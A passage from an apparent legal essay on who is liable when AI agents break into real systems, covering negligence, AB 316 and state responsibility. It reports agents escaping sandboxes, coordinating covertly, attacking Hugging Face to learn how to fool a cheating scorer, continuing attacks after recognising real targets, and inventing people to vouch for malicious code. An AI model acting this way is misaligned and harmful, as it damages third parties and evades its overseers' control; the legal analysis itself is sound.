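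Krook also considers making it a crime to deliberately bypass a model's safeguards. This would have covered GTG-1002's operators from the moment they deceived Claude, whether or not any break-in followed. Krook's objection is that researchers also bypass safeguards, often to test them. A defence for genuine research could partly answer this. The larger weakness is that the offence would mostly catch people who are already guilty of something else. The sales manager who asked for lawful research didn't bypass any safeguards, and neither does a criminal who downloads a model after someone else has removed them.

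Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor address what they call "hard AI crime", in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no person is to blame. Their 2024 article, as quoted by Krook, proposes "a new punitive regime, separate from criminal law" to deter the agents themselves. Krook's main objection is that it is hard to say what would be punished. A user could get around a penalty on one running copy of the agent by opening a new session, while a penalty on the whole model would affect every other user's copy, nearly all of which did nothing wrong. A penalty also deters an agent only if the prospect of it changes what the agent does. A developer could train a model to avoid penalties, but could just as well train it to avoid break-ins.

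In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch took the idea of convicting an AI seriously. They answered the usual objection, that a machine has no guilty mind, by pointing out that the law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own either. They thought convicting an AI might bring some benefits, such as publicly condemning the harm done to victims. But a company has money to lose and managers who can change how it behaves, whereas an agent may have neither, so the punishment would fall on its owner or on nobody. Abbott and Sarch concluded that smaller changes would be better, including wider civil liability and new offences for people who are careless in developing or operating an AI.

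An offence of careless operation would at least depend on something the engineer could control, such as whether she had restricted the agent to the company's own addresses. It is hard to decide what would be careless enough to convict her, because the technology changes every few months and there is little settled practice to compare her with.

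## Who answers when nobody ordered the attack?

A company can owe compensation for carelessness that isn't a crime, so victims of attacks that nobody ordered are more likely to see someone held responsible in a civil court than in a criminal one. Several organisations disclosed such attacks in 2026. The ones described here all began as tests of how well AI models can hack. What a victim could claim depends a good deal on how people supervised the agents.

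### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents worked in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with no direct access to the internet, but they escaped through an internal store of software packages that they shared.

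OpenAI relied on network barriers and on alarms in its infrastructure. It also had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mainly applied this to internal coding work and not to research tests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes four occasions on which its staff learned that something was wrong:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
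| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents in ExploitGym were scanning the internal network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the package store, and somebody had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
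| 19 July | Internal accounts were behaving oddly | Stopped the test and, on 20 July, connected it with Hugging Face |

The first three warnings came before the attack. On 8 July, a day after the tests restarted, agents regained internet access, and they then got around the rebuilt barriers through a previously unknown flaw. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, using login details that its users had exposed online and weaknesses in the company's software. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one small part of the system to administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

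Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

A supervisor on the loop needs time to notice, understand and act before the harm is done. OpenAI had that time, because about 76 hours passed between the agents' first contact with the outside internet and their first theft of internal data from Hugging Face. The alarm that ended the test came eight days after the theft. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

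### Why did the agents attack?

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up in the package store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

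Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, but ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks are 22 per cent of the total but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

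The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't rely on these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records for cheating. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

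The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They also gave each other orders. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Somebody reading those messages could trace a particular step only to the agent that assigned it.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the victim's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over five days. Humans apparently took none of those actions, but they did make important decisions when they switched off the filters, let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July.

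The outside inquiry is much better evidence about the agents than about whether OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed the seven questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from the published account. The researchers agreed not to examine whether the safeguards or the company's response were adequate, which is what a court would most want to know. They also had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably.

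### Intrusions from other tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The task was to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The earliest break-in was in April. Neither company noticed at the time, and Anthropic concedes that watching the logs in real time would have helped. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

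Three Claude models were involved. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the systems were real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

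Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, since Claude had been misled about its environment. That may be fair to Claude, but it wouldn't help Anthropic much in court, because it is easier to prove that a company left a connection open by mistake than that it should have predicted what a model would do.

Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a test. According to The Indian Express, Meta blamed Irregular, saying a faulty configuration had given the model internet access.

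According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in a simulated network. It deliberately left the internet connection open to see what models could do with the resources of a real attacker. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

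AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. The agents' behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. People could intervene quickly once they knew, but in all of these cases where the timing is known, noticing took days or months.

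### Was anyone negligent?

Legal experts expect most civil claims over such attacks to be for negligence, according to The Indian Express. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty by taking too little care, and caused harm that the law compensates. Most of these elements depend partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, because nobody has to guard against a danger that a reasonable person wouldn't have expected.

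US judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, another 10,000 runs would produce about 0.21 incidents. If each incident cost its victims $1 million (an invented figure), the expected loss would be about $210,000, far more than the cost of having an engineer check that the test machines are offline. Courts rarely do this calculation with real numbers, and three incidents are too few to give a reliable rate. But the calculation shows why a tiny risk per run is a poor excuse for a company that does many runs.

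Hugging Face could argue from what OpenAI knew at the time rather than from averages. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents in this test were misbehaving, and by 5 July they knew that the package store had been taken over. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

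OpenAI can reasonably point out that it acted on 5 July by removing the shared password that the agents had exploited and blocking the routes it knew about. The agents then found a different flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about. But a victim usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact route. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise at the time how significant the message board was. This is a weak defence, since courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

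OpenAI's statements about its new monitoring look damaging because they suggest that a feasible precaution would have caught the agents in time. In US federal courts, however, a victim can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A victim can still use the improvement to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. Several appeals courts have also held that the rule doesn't cover a company's own analysis of what went wrong.

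Even a victim who proves carelessness may struggle to show a kind of harm that courts will compensate. US courts are reluctant to award compensation in negligence cases for purely financial losses, as opposed to injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby. A hacked company mostly loses staff time and customers' confidence. The supplier whose records the freight company's agent deleted might do better, if a court counted the records as property. The federal hacking statute lets victims recover the cost of investigating a break-in, but only if they prove the same intent that prosecutors would have to prove.

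### Each disclosure weakens the next defence

A court judges foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if sued, but that later defendants couldn't. He told the news agency AFP that proving a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Lawyers have started giving their clients the same warning. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concludes that two disclosures in nine days don't prove a pattern across the industry but do mean the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

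Anthropic has the best claim to have been surprised, because its first break-in happened in April, before any of these disclosures, although the evidence was in its own logs. OpenAI had no public precedent either, but it had plenty of private warning. AISI's agents started attacking real people four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

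AISI could answer that its case was different, because OpenAI had disclosed an escape from a sealed environment, whereas AISI's agents were allowed on the internet. Arguments like this will get harder to make as examples accumulate. They may still work for companies that use agents for ordinary office work, because every example so far comes from a hacking test, and most of those tests had safety filters switched off. The freight company's engineer, who sent an agent to look for weak points in a network, would have a weaker argument than a sales manager who asked one to compile a list of customers.

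### Why an employee's break-in is different

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that if an OpenAI employee had been given the same test, got stuck and broken into Hugging Face to find out how it was marked, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's conduct, but that the law treats an AI agent's conduct "very differently, at least for now".

The difference comes from vicarious liability. An employer has to pay for civil wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. The law passes the employee's liability on to the employer. Software can't commit a civil wrong, so there is no liability to pass on. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents.

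Treating an AI agent as a tool therefore helps the prosecutor when an operator wanted a break-in, because the operator counts as the person who did it. If nobody wanted the break-in, the same treatment helps the company, because the victim has to find fault with something the company itself did.

Weil's contrast is slightly overstated, because employers aren't liable for everything their staff do. A court might decide that an employee who hacked another company to cheat in a test was acting outside the scope of his job. But US courts usually ask whether the employee was acting at least partly to serve the employer, and the attack by OpenAI's agents was directed at finishing the work it had given them.

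Legislators or courts could make companies vicariously liable for what their AI agents do. The company decides how many agents to run, gains from their work and is the only one in a position to supervise them. Under present law it may also face less liability for giving a risky job to software than to a person, which would be a perverse incentive. Courts would still have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by software. They could ask whether the act would have been a civil wrong if a person had done it. That question is easy to answer for the agents that attacked Hugging Face but harder for Claude, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation. A person who believed that might be blameless, in which case the fault would lie with whoever left the connection open.

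### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never sold. US courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and they apply the same limits on purely financial losses.

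The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but a company in Hugging Face's position wouldn't.

A few activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the damage, however careful they were. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want this kind of strict liability when an AI agent breaks out and causes damage. Others would rather ask whether the company was negligent or had an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

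US courts generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. A victim who convincingly argues that better monitoring would have stopped the agents therefore strengthens its negligence claim but weakens its case for strict liability. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the comparison with explosives becomes more persuasive.

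Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what happened inside an AI company, where nearly all the evidence is. The main objection is that a company that expected to pay regardless of fault might not search as hard for break-ins. Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that publishing their own report might make AI companies less willing to let outsiders investigate. But a company that hides a break-in also takes a risk, because the victim may trace it anyway. Hugging Face might have done so from the OpenAI server name that turned up in its investigation.

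Tokson describes the standard of care as "a bit unwritten", because no court has yet had to decide what reasonable care requires of a company whose agent escapes.

### Several defendants, and victims at fault

OpenAI built the model, ran the test and controlled the sandbox, so it was both developer and deployer. In the other cases these roles were split. Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, while Irregular supplied the environment. AISI chose to open the internet connection and to switch off the developers' hacking filters, which it could do as a trusted tester, but Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models. A victim would probably sue everyone who could have prevented the harm and let them argue about each one's share of the damages. The Indian Express cites one expert's comparison to a homeowner who sues the shop that sold a faulty product, after which the shop claims against the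 manufacturer.

A company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, but it is liable for its own, such as failing to check what the contractor set up. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, which would make it hard to put all the blame on Irregular.

The defendants could also blame the victims. Hugging Face's users had left working login details on the public internet, and its software had weaknesses. In most US states, a court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If Hugging Face lost $1 million and a jury found it 20 per cent responsible, it would recover at most $800,000. Hugging Face's customers might also sue it if the intrusion had exposed their data.

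### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under the California Legislature's text, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, before all the incidents described here.

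The law covers developers, deployers and operators. It defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual environments, which clearly includes agents.

But AB 316 only removes a defence. It gives victims no new right to sue and doesn't make anyone liable without fault. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far other people were to blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

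Suppose the supplier sues the freight company in California over the deleted records. The freight company can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent did it, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to leave the company's network. The second argument relies on the agent's autonomy almost as much as the first, but it is a better one for a court to hear because the court must then examine what the company knew, which warnings it had and what it did about them.

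The law's supporters didn't claim that it did much more than this. A letter urging the governor to sign it, published by the University of San Diego (2025), described it as clarifying what even the bill's opponents agreed the law should be. Two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, had told the California Assembly that the bill was premature, would hold back innovation and would increase liability. The text seems to increase liability only if courts would otherwise have accepted the defence. The law may have a bigger practical effect on settlement talks, where a company can no longer threaten to spend years arguing that its software was an independent cause.

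AB 316 wouldn't have changed the result for an operator who intended a break-in, since he couldn't have escaped liability by blaming his tool anyway. It also doesn't supply the missing step in vicarious liability. A victim in Hugging Face's position still has to prove that somebody at the company was careless.

### What has happened to the companies?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company wouldn't take legal action "at this time", although he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Time limits for negligence claims in California and New York run to at least two years, so the company could still sue. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as strongly believing that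 OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Calo doesn't expect a criminal case to succeed.

An official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't be the only reason for it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry in September into the breach itself.

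A regulator can avoid some of the problems a victim would face. US authorities have acted against companies that allegedly misrepresented their security safeguards before a breach. In such a case, the regulator compares what the company told the public about its safeguards with what it had in place. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether an agent's act counts as the company's own, or put a price on the harm to Hugging Face.

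## When is a state or a commander responsible?

If a government was behind an attack, convicting the operator or suing the deployer doesn't hold the government responsible. Another state can do that only under international law. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments generally treat the ones on attribution as binding customary law.

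A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches one of its international obligations. The victim doesn't usually have to prove that anybody in the government meant harm, which makes this law quite different from criminal law. Four of the Articles matter most for attribution:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as armed forces and intelligence agencies. It also covers bodies that are private on paper but depend completely on the state.
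- Article 5 covers bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm with a legal mandate to defend government networks.
- Article 8 covers private people and groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own, usually afterwards.

Under Article 7, a state is still responsible for the actions of its organs, and of the bodies in Article 5, when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. No such rule covers private groups that go beyond their instructions.

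### How much control is enough?

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the contras' abuses would be acts of the United States only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. Malik and colleagues point out that even choosing the group's targets and planning its operations as a whole weren't enough.

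Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* seems to give more weight to the choice of targets. He takes effective control to mean taking part in planning, choosing targets and giving support throughout, so that the state controls how the operation starts, proceeds and ends. The two readings are compatible if choosing targets is part of effective control but isn't enough on its own. Either way, the test is hard to meet. The court applied it in *Nicaragua* and in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), and found no effective control in either.

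The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, "overall control", in *Tadić* (1999). Under this test, a state must both support an organised armed group and help organise, coordinate or plan its operations. In Mačák's example, a state that gave hackers malware it had developed and coordinated the choice of targets with them would probably have overall control but not effective control.

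The Sino-European Expert Working Group treats effective control as the majority view. It accepts that overall control, the looser test, might suit cyber operations better because states often keep their links to hackers informal and deniable, but it thinks it is too early to say that the law has changed. Overall control also wouldn't cover many hackers, because the tribunal designed it for armed groups with a chain of command, which a few people in a chat room don't have. Chatham House, a British policy institute, writes that overall control is generally considered sufficient for deciding whether a state broke the law of armed conflict, so the choice of test may be less settled in wartime.

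### One attack, four kinds of attacker

Suppose AI agents break into the computers that run a foreign country's main container port, and no ship can unload for three days. The agents take 2,000 actions in each version of this example, but different people run them.

| Who runs the agents | Main rule | Is the attack the state's act? | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military cyber unit | Article 4 | Yes | Nothing |
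| A contractor that the state hired to do it | Article 5 or 8 | Yes, within its orders | Agents may exceed the orders |
| A private group to which the state gave targets | Article 8 | Only if the state ordered, directed or controlled it | Approvals become evidence of control |
| A private company that ordered no attack | None, unless Article 11 applies | No | An attack can happen without an order |

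The military unit is an organ of the state, so what it does is the state's conduct, whether an officer approves all 2,000 actions or starts the agents and stops watching. Malik and colleagues warn against asking whether the state had effective control here, because that test is for actors outside the state and would make an easy case harder.

A state also can't avoid responsibility by saying that its AI agents exceeded their orders. The Working Group gives the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. His state is responsible, and it would be odd if giving the same job to software changed that. The main exception is private conduct, so if the officer used his unit's AI agents to steal cryptocurrency for himself, the theft wouldn't be the state's act.

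If national law gives the contractor governmental authority and it attacks the port in that role, Article 5 applies and the state is responsible even if the contractor disobeys its instructions. If the contractor is just a company that the state paid to attack the port, Article 8 applies and the state is responsible only for acts within its instructions. In Mačák's hypothetical example, a government hires a company to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, and the company's staff use their access to attack another country. That attack isn't attributable to the government because it went beyond what the company was hired to do.

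Agents could make such excesses much more common. If the contractor's agents shut down the port and then attack a second port that uses the same software, the state may be responsible for the first attack but not the second. A government might therefore write a narrow order and privately hope that the agents exceed it. A vague order is riskier for the government. Mačák argues that a state that gives deliberately vague instructions bears the risk of how others interpret them, so an order to attack "any port with this weakness" would probably cover both attacks.

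### Approval gates as evidence of control

In the third version, the state gives targets to a private group. If the state wrote "shut down this port on Friday", that is an instruction, and Article 8 applies without proof of control. If it sent a list of ports it found interesting, it probably isn't responsible. Chatham House notes that suggesting targets or providing money isn't enough by itself, and the Working Group says the same of supplying tools, harbouring hackers and tolerating their actions.

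The approval gates matter in cases between these. Suppose the group's agents stop before breaking in, before using stolen passwords and before shutting the port's systems down, and a military intelligence officer decides each time whether they continue. The officer then controls how the attack starts, proceeds and ends, which is close to a description of effective control. If a member of the group makes the same decisions instead, they are strong evidence that the group controlled the attack but no evidence that the state did.

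GTG-1002 had approval gates of this kind, but Anthropic hasn't published who answered the requests. Anthropic called the group state-sponsored, but the court in *Nicaragua* found sponsorship alone insufficient to make a state responsible. If the operators were themselves intelligence officers, Article 4 would apply and the gates would matter little to that question. An investigator would need to connect the approvals to someone in government if the operators were freelancers.

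The outcome is less clear if the officer was only on the loop, with a live feed and a stop button he never used. The Working Group describes effective control as including the power to frustrate an operation's success, and he had that power. But the United States could have cut off its aid to the contras, and the court didn't accept that this potential control was enough. A stop button for one attack is a more specific power than a threat to withdraw aid, so it is better evidence of effective control, though probably not conclusive.

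Article 8 also mentions "direction", which courts have rarely discussed. Mačák takes it to mean an ongoing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate group without ordering each act. He applies it to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that most observers blame on the United States and Israel. Separate teams, some possibly outside government, reportedly wrote parts of it without knowing the whole plan. Direction might also fit an official who keeps revising the written instructions that a private group's AI agents follow, because his revisions shape every attack even if he approves none of them. GTG-20006's operators revised their own agents' instructions in a similar way.

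Removing the gates therefore doesn't remove the state's responsibility, but it changes what a victim must prove. Instead of looking for a series of decisions, the victim has to find the original order, which might be a single message or conversation.

### When nobody ordered the attack

In the fourth version, an agent that a private company is testing escapes and shuts down the port. No state organ acted and no government gave instructions, so the attack isn't the state's act. The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A government isn't responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company is based in its territory.

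The state could still become responsible under Article 11 by adopting the attack as its own. It would have to identify the conduct and clearly accept responsibility for it. Approving of the result or benefiting from it isn't enough. In 2017 President Putin speculated that patriotic Russian hackers might have interfered in US elections. Chatham House thinks such comments probably fall short, but that an unequivocal endorsement of the hackers as part of a Russian state effort might have qualified. A minister who said the port deserved the attack would be in roughly the same position as Putin.

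The answer changes if a government body runs the test. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so its agents' attacks on real people and organisations are very probably attributable to the United Kingdom under Article 4, even though nobody ordered them. The United Kingdom did not necessarily break international law, since the institute found no evidence of real harm and it isn't obvious which obligation the agents' actions would have breached.

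### Does a person have to have acted?

The institute's agents raise a problem that lawyers were discussing before language-model agents existed. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, treat Stuxnet as an early example of an autonomous capability. People had to help it into the Iranian plant, but it then manipulated the plant's systems without instructions from its makers. In a chapter of the book, Samuli Haataja examines how the rules of attribution apply to such capabilities.

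The difficulty is that the Articles were written for human conduct. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that if nobody's act or omission contributed to a breach, there is nothing to attribute. She doesn't think this lets states off, because the relevant human act can be an earlier one:

- If an operator really controls the system, his own conduct is the basis for attribution.
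- If the system acts alone once switched on, like an air defence battery in automatic mode, the basis is the decision to deploy it and the limits that people set for it.
- If an operator formally approves the system's suggestions but can't assess them, the decision to adopt a system that works this way may be a better basis than his click.

Boutin concludes that military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility. Her second case fits the AI Security Institute well, because people there decided to run the test with the internet connection open, although nobody chose the agents' targets.

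*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) reaches the same result with a simpler argument. A commander is an organ of the state, so his decision to use an unsuitable weapon is enough to attribute the breach to the state. Boutin thinks attribution needs a causal link between a human act and the breach, but Pacholska doesn't. This difference would matter only if a system had changed so much since deployment that nobody could trace its behaviour to a human decision. The behaviour of today's agents can be traced to one, because somebody has to start them and give them access.

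Pacholska proposes treating weapons more autonomous than any that exist as agents of the state, in the legal sense of somebody through whom a state acts, much like a state organ. The state would then be directly responsible for what the weapon did, rather than responsible through the commander. She presents this as a possible change to the law, not as current law. She thinks it would be fairer to commanders, who might otherwise face discipline or prosecution after using a properly tested weapon that malfunctioned.

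Boutin considers a similar idea, in which an advanced AI would count as acting on a state's instructions under Article 8. She objects that it would encourage people to think of machines as independent beings with legal or moral standing. Pacholska tries to avoid this by limiting her proposal to state responsibility, so the machine would gain no rights and bear no blame. Her proposal may solve a smaller problem than it seems to, since a state can already be responsible without any individual being guilty. It also wouldn't help with private groups, where the dispute is about whom the groups were acting for.

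### Spying, and breaches that depend on effects

A state is responsible for a cyberattack only if the attack is attributable to it and breaches international law, and espionage often doesn't meet the second condition. International law has no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network to copy data violates sovereignty. Even if a victim state proved that Chinese officials approved every step of GTG-1002, it might struggle to name the rule that China broke. Chatham House finds that governments rarely mention international law when they publicly blame another state for an attack. One reason is that some want to keep the rules vague enough to allow their own operations.

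The port is a stronger case. Shutting it down could violate the country's sovereignty or, if the aim was to coerce its government, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. It might even be an unlawful use of force if the damage resembled that of a military attack.

Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that international law should judge such attacks by their effects, what caused them and whether the effects were reasonably foreseeable. He thinks it makes little sense to try to reconstruct what a government intended when an opaque system chose the steps. He would hold a state responsible for the predictable results if it releases an agent without adequate tests, safeguards or supervision. His example is again Stuxnet, which spread far beyond the plant it was built to attack.

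This is a sensible way to decide whether a state has broken a rule, and for the use of force it is close to existing law. It helps little with attribution. A government may foresee that local hackers will attack a port, but under Article 8 foreseeing an attack isn't the same as controlling it. Intention also still matters under the rules. Pacholska argues that soldiers who attack civilians because of an honest and reasonable mistake don't violate the principle of distinction, the rule against making civilians the target. She cites a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that shelling had destroyed civilian property but didn't find that Eritrea had meant to target civilians.

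The principle of distinction and the duty to take precautions when planning an attack apply only in armed conflict. The Articles on State Responsibility and the bans on intervention and the use of force also apply in peacetime. Nothing Anthropic has published connects GTG-1002 to an armed conflict, so the group's victims can't rely on the wartime rules.

### Due diligence when attribution fails

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop someone else's attack. The idea comes from the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), in which British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice didn't establish who had laid the mines, but held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The court said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

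Lawyers call this duty "due diligence". It requires reasonable effort, not success. If the port's government told the company's government that agents in a particular data centre were attacking the port, and the company's government ignored the message when it could have had the agents shut down, it might have breached the duty. The victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone in that government had ordered or controlled the attack.

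Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations group of government experts adopted it as a voluntary norm in 2015. Chatham House reports that the European Union, the African Union and most states that have published a position consider it binding, but that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't accept it as customary law. This is a problem for victims of runaway agents, because the organisations that disclosed such attacks in 2026 were all American except one, which was British.

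States also disagree about how much a government has to know before it must act, and about whether it must prevent attacks as well as end them. The speed of AI agents makes the first dispute more important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only hours, and OpenAI itself didn't know about the break-in. If a government has to act only once it has actual knowledge of an attack, a fast attack may be over before the duty begins. The duty is more useful against a long campaign, or against a second attack from the same place.

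If a state breaches an obligation, the victim state may respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disabling the servers used in an attack. Countermeasures can't involve force. France and Switzerland have said that a failure of due diligence can also justify them.

### What must a commander have known?

State responsibility doesn't punish anybody, so the people who run an operation can face separate criminal charges. A commander who orders a war crime is directly guilty of it. Command responsibility covers a commander who fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

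Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commanders "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power. The standard is more forgiving for civilian superiors, such as the head of a civilian intelligence agency, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

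This rule fits agents badly because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If an operator deliberately sends agents against a hospital, his commander may be responsible for not stopping him. If the operator gave a lawful order and the agents reached the hospital on their own, there may be no subordinate's crime to hold the commander responsible for. Vicarious liability fails for companies in much the same way.

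To be responsible, the commander must also have had some warning. Suppose he authorises a wartime attack on an enemy's air defence network. Forty seconds in, an agent crosses into a connected hospital system and shuts it down. The first alert reaches him ten minutes later. Beforehand, he knew only that agents sometimes stray.

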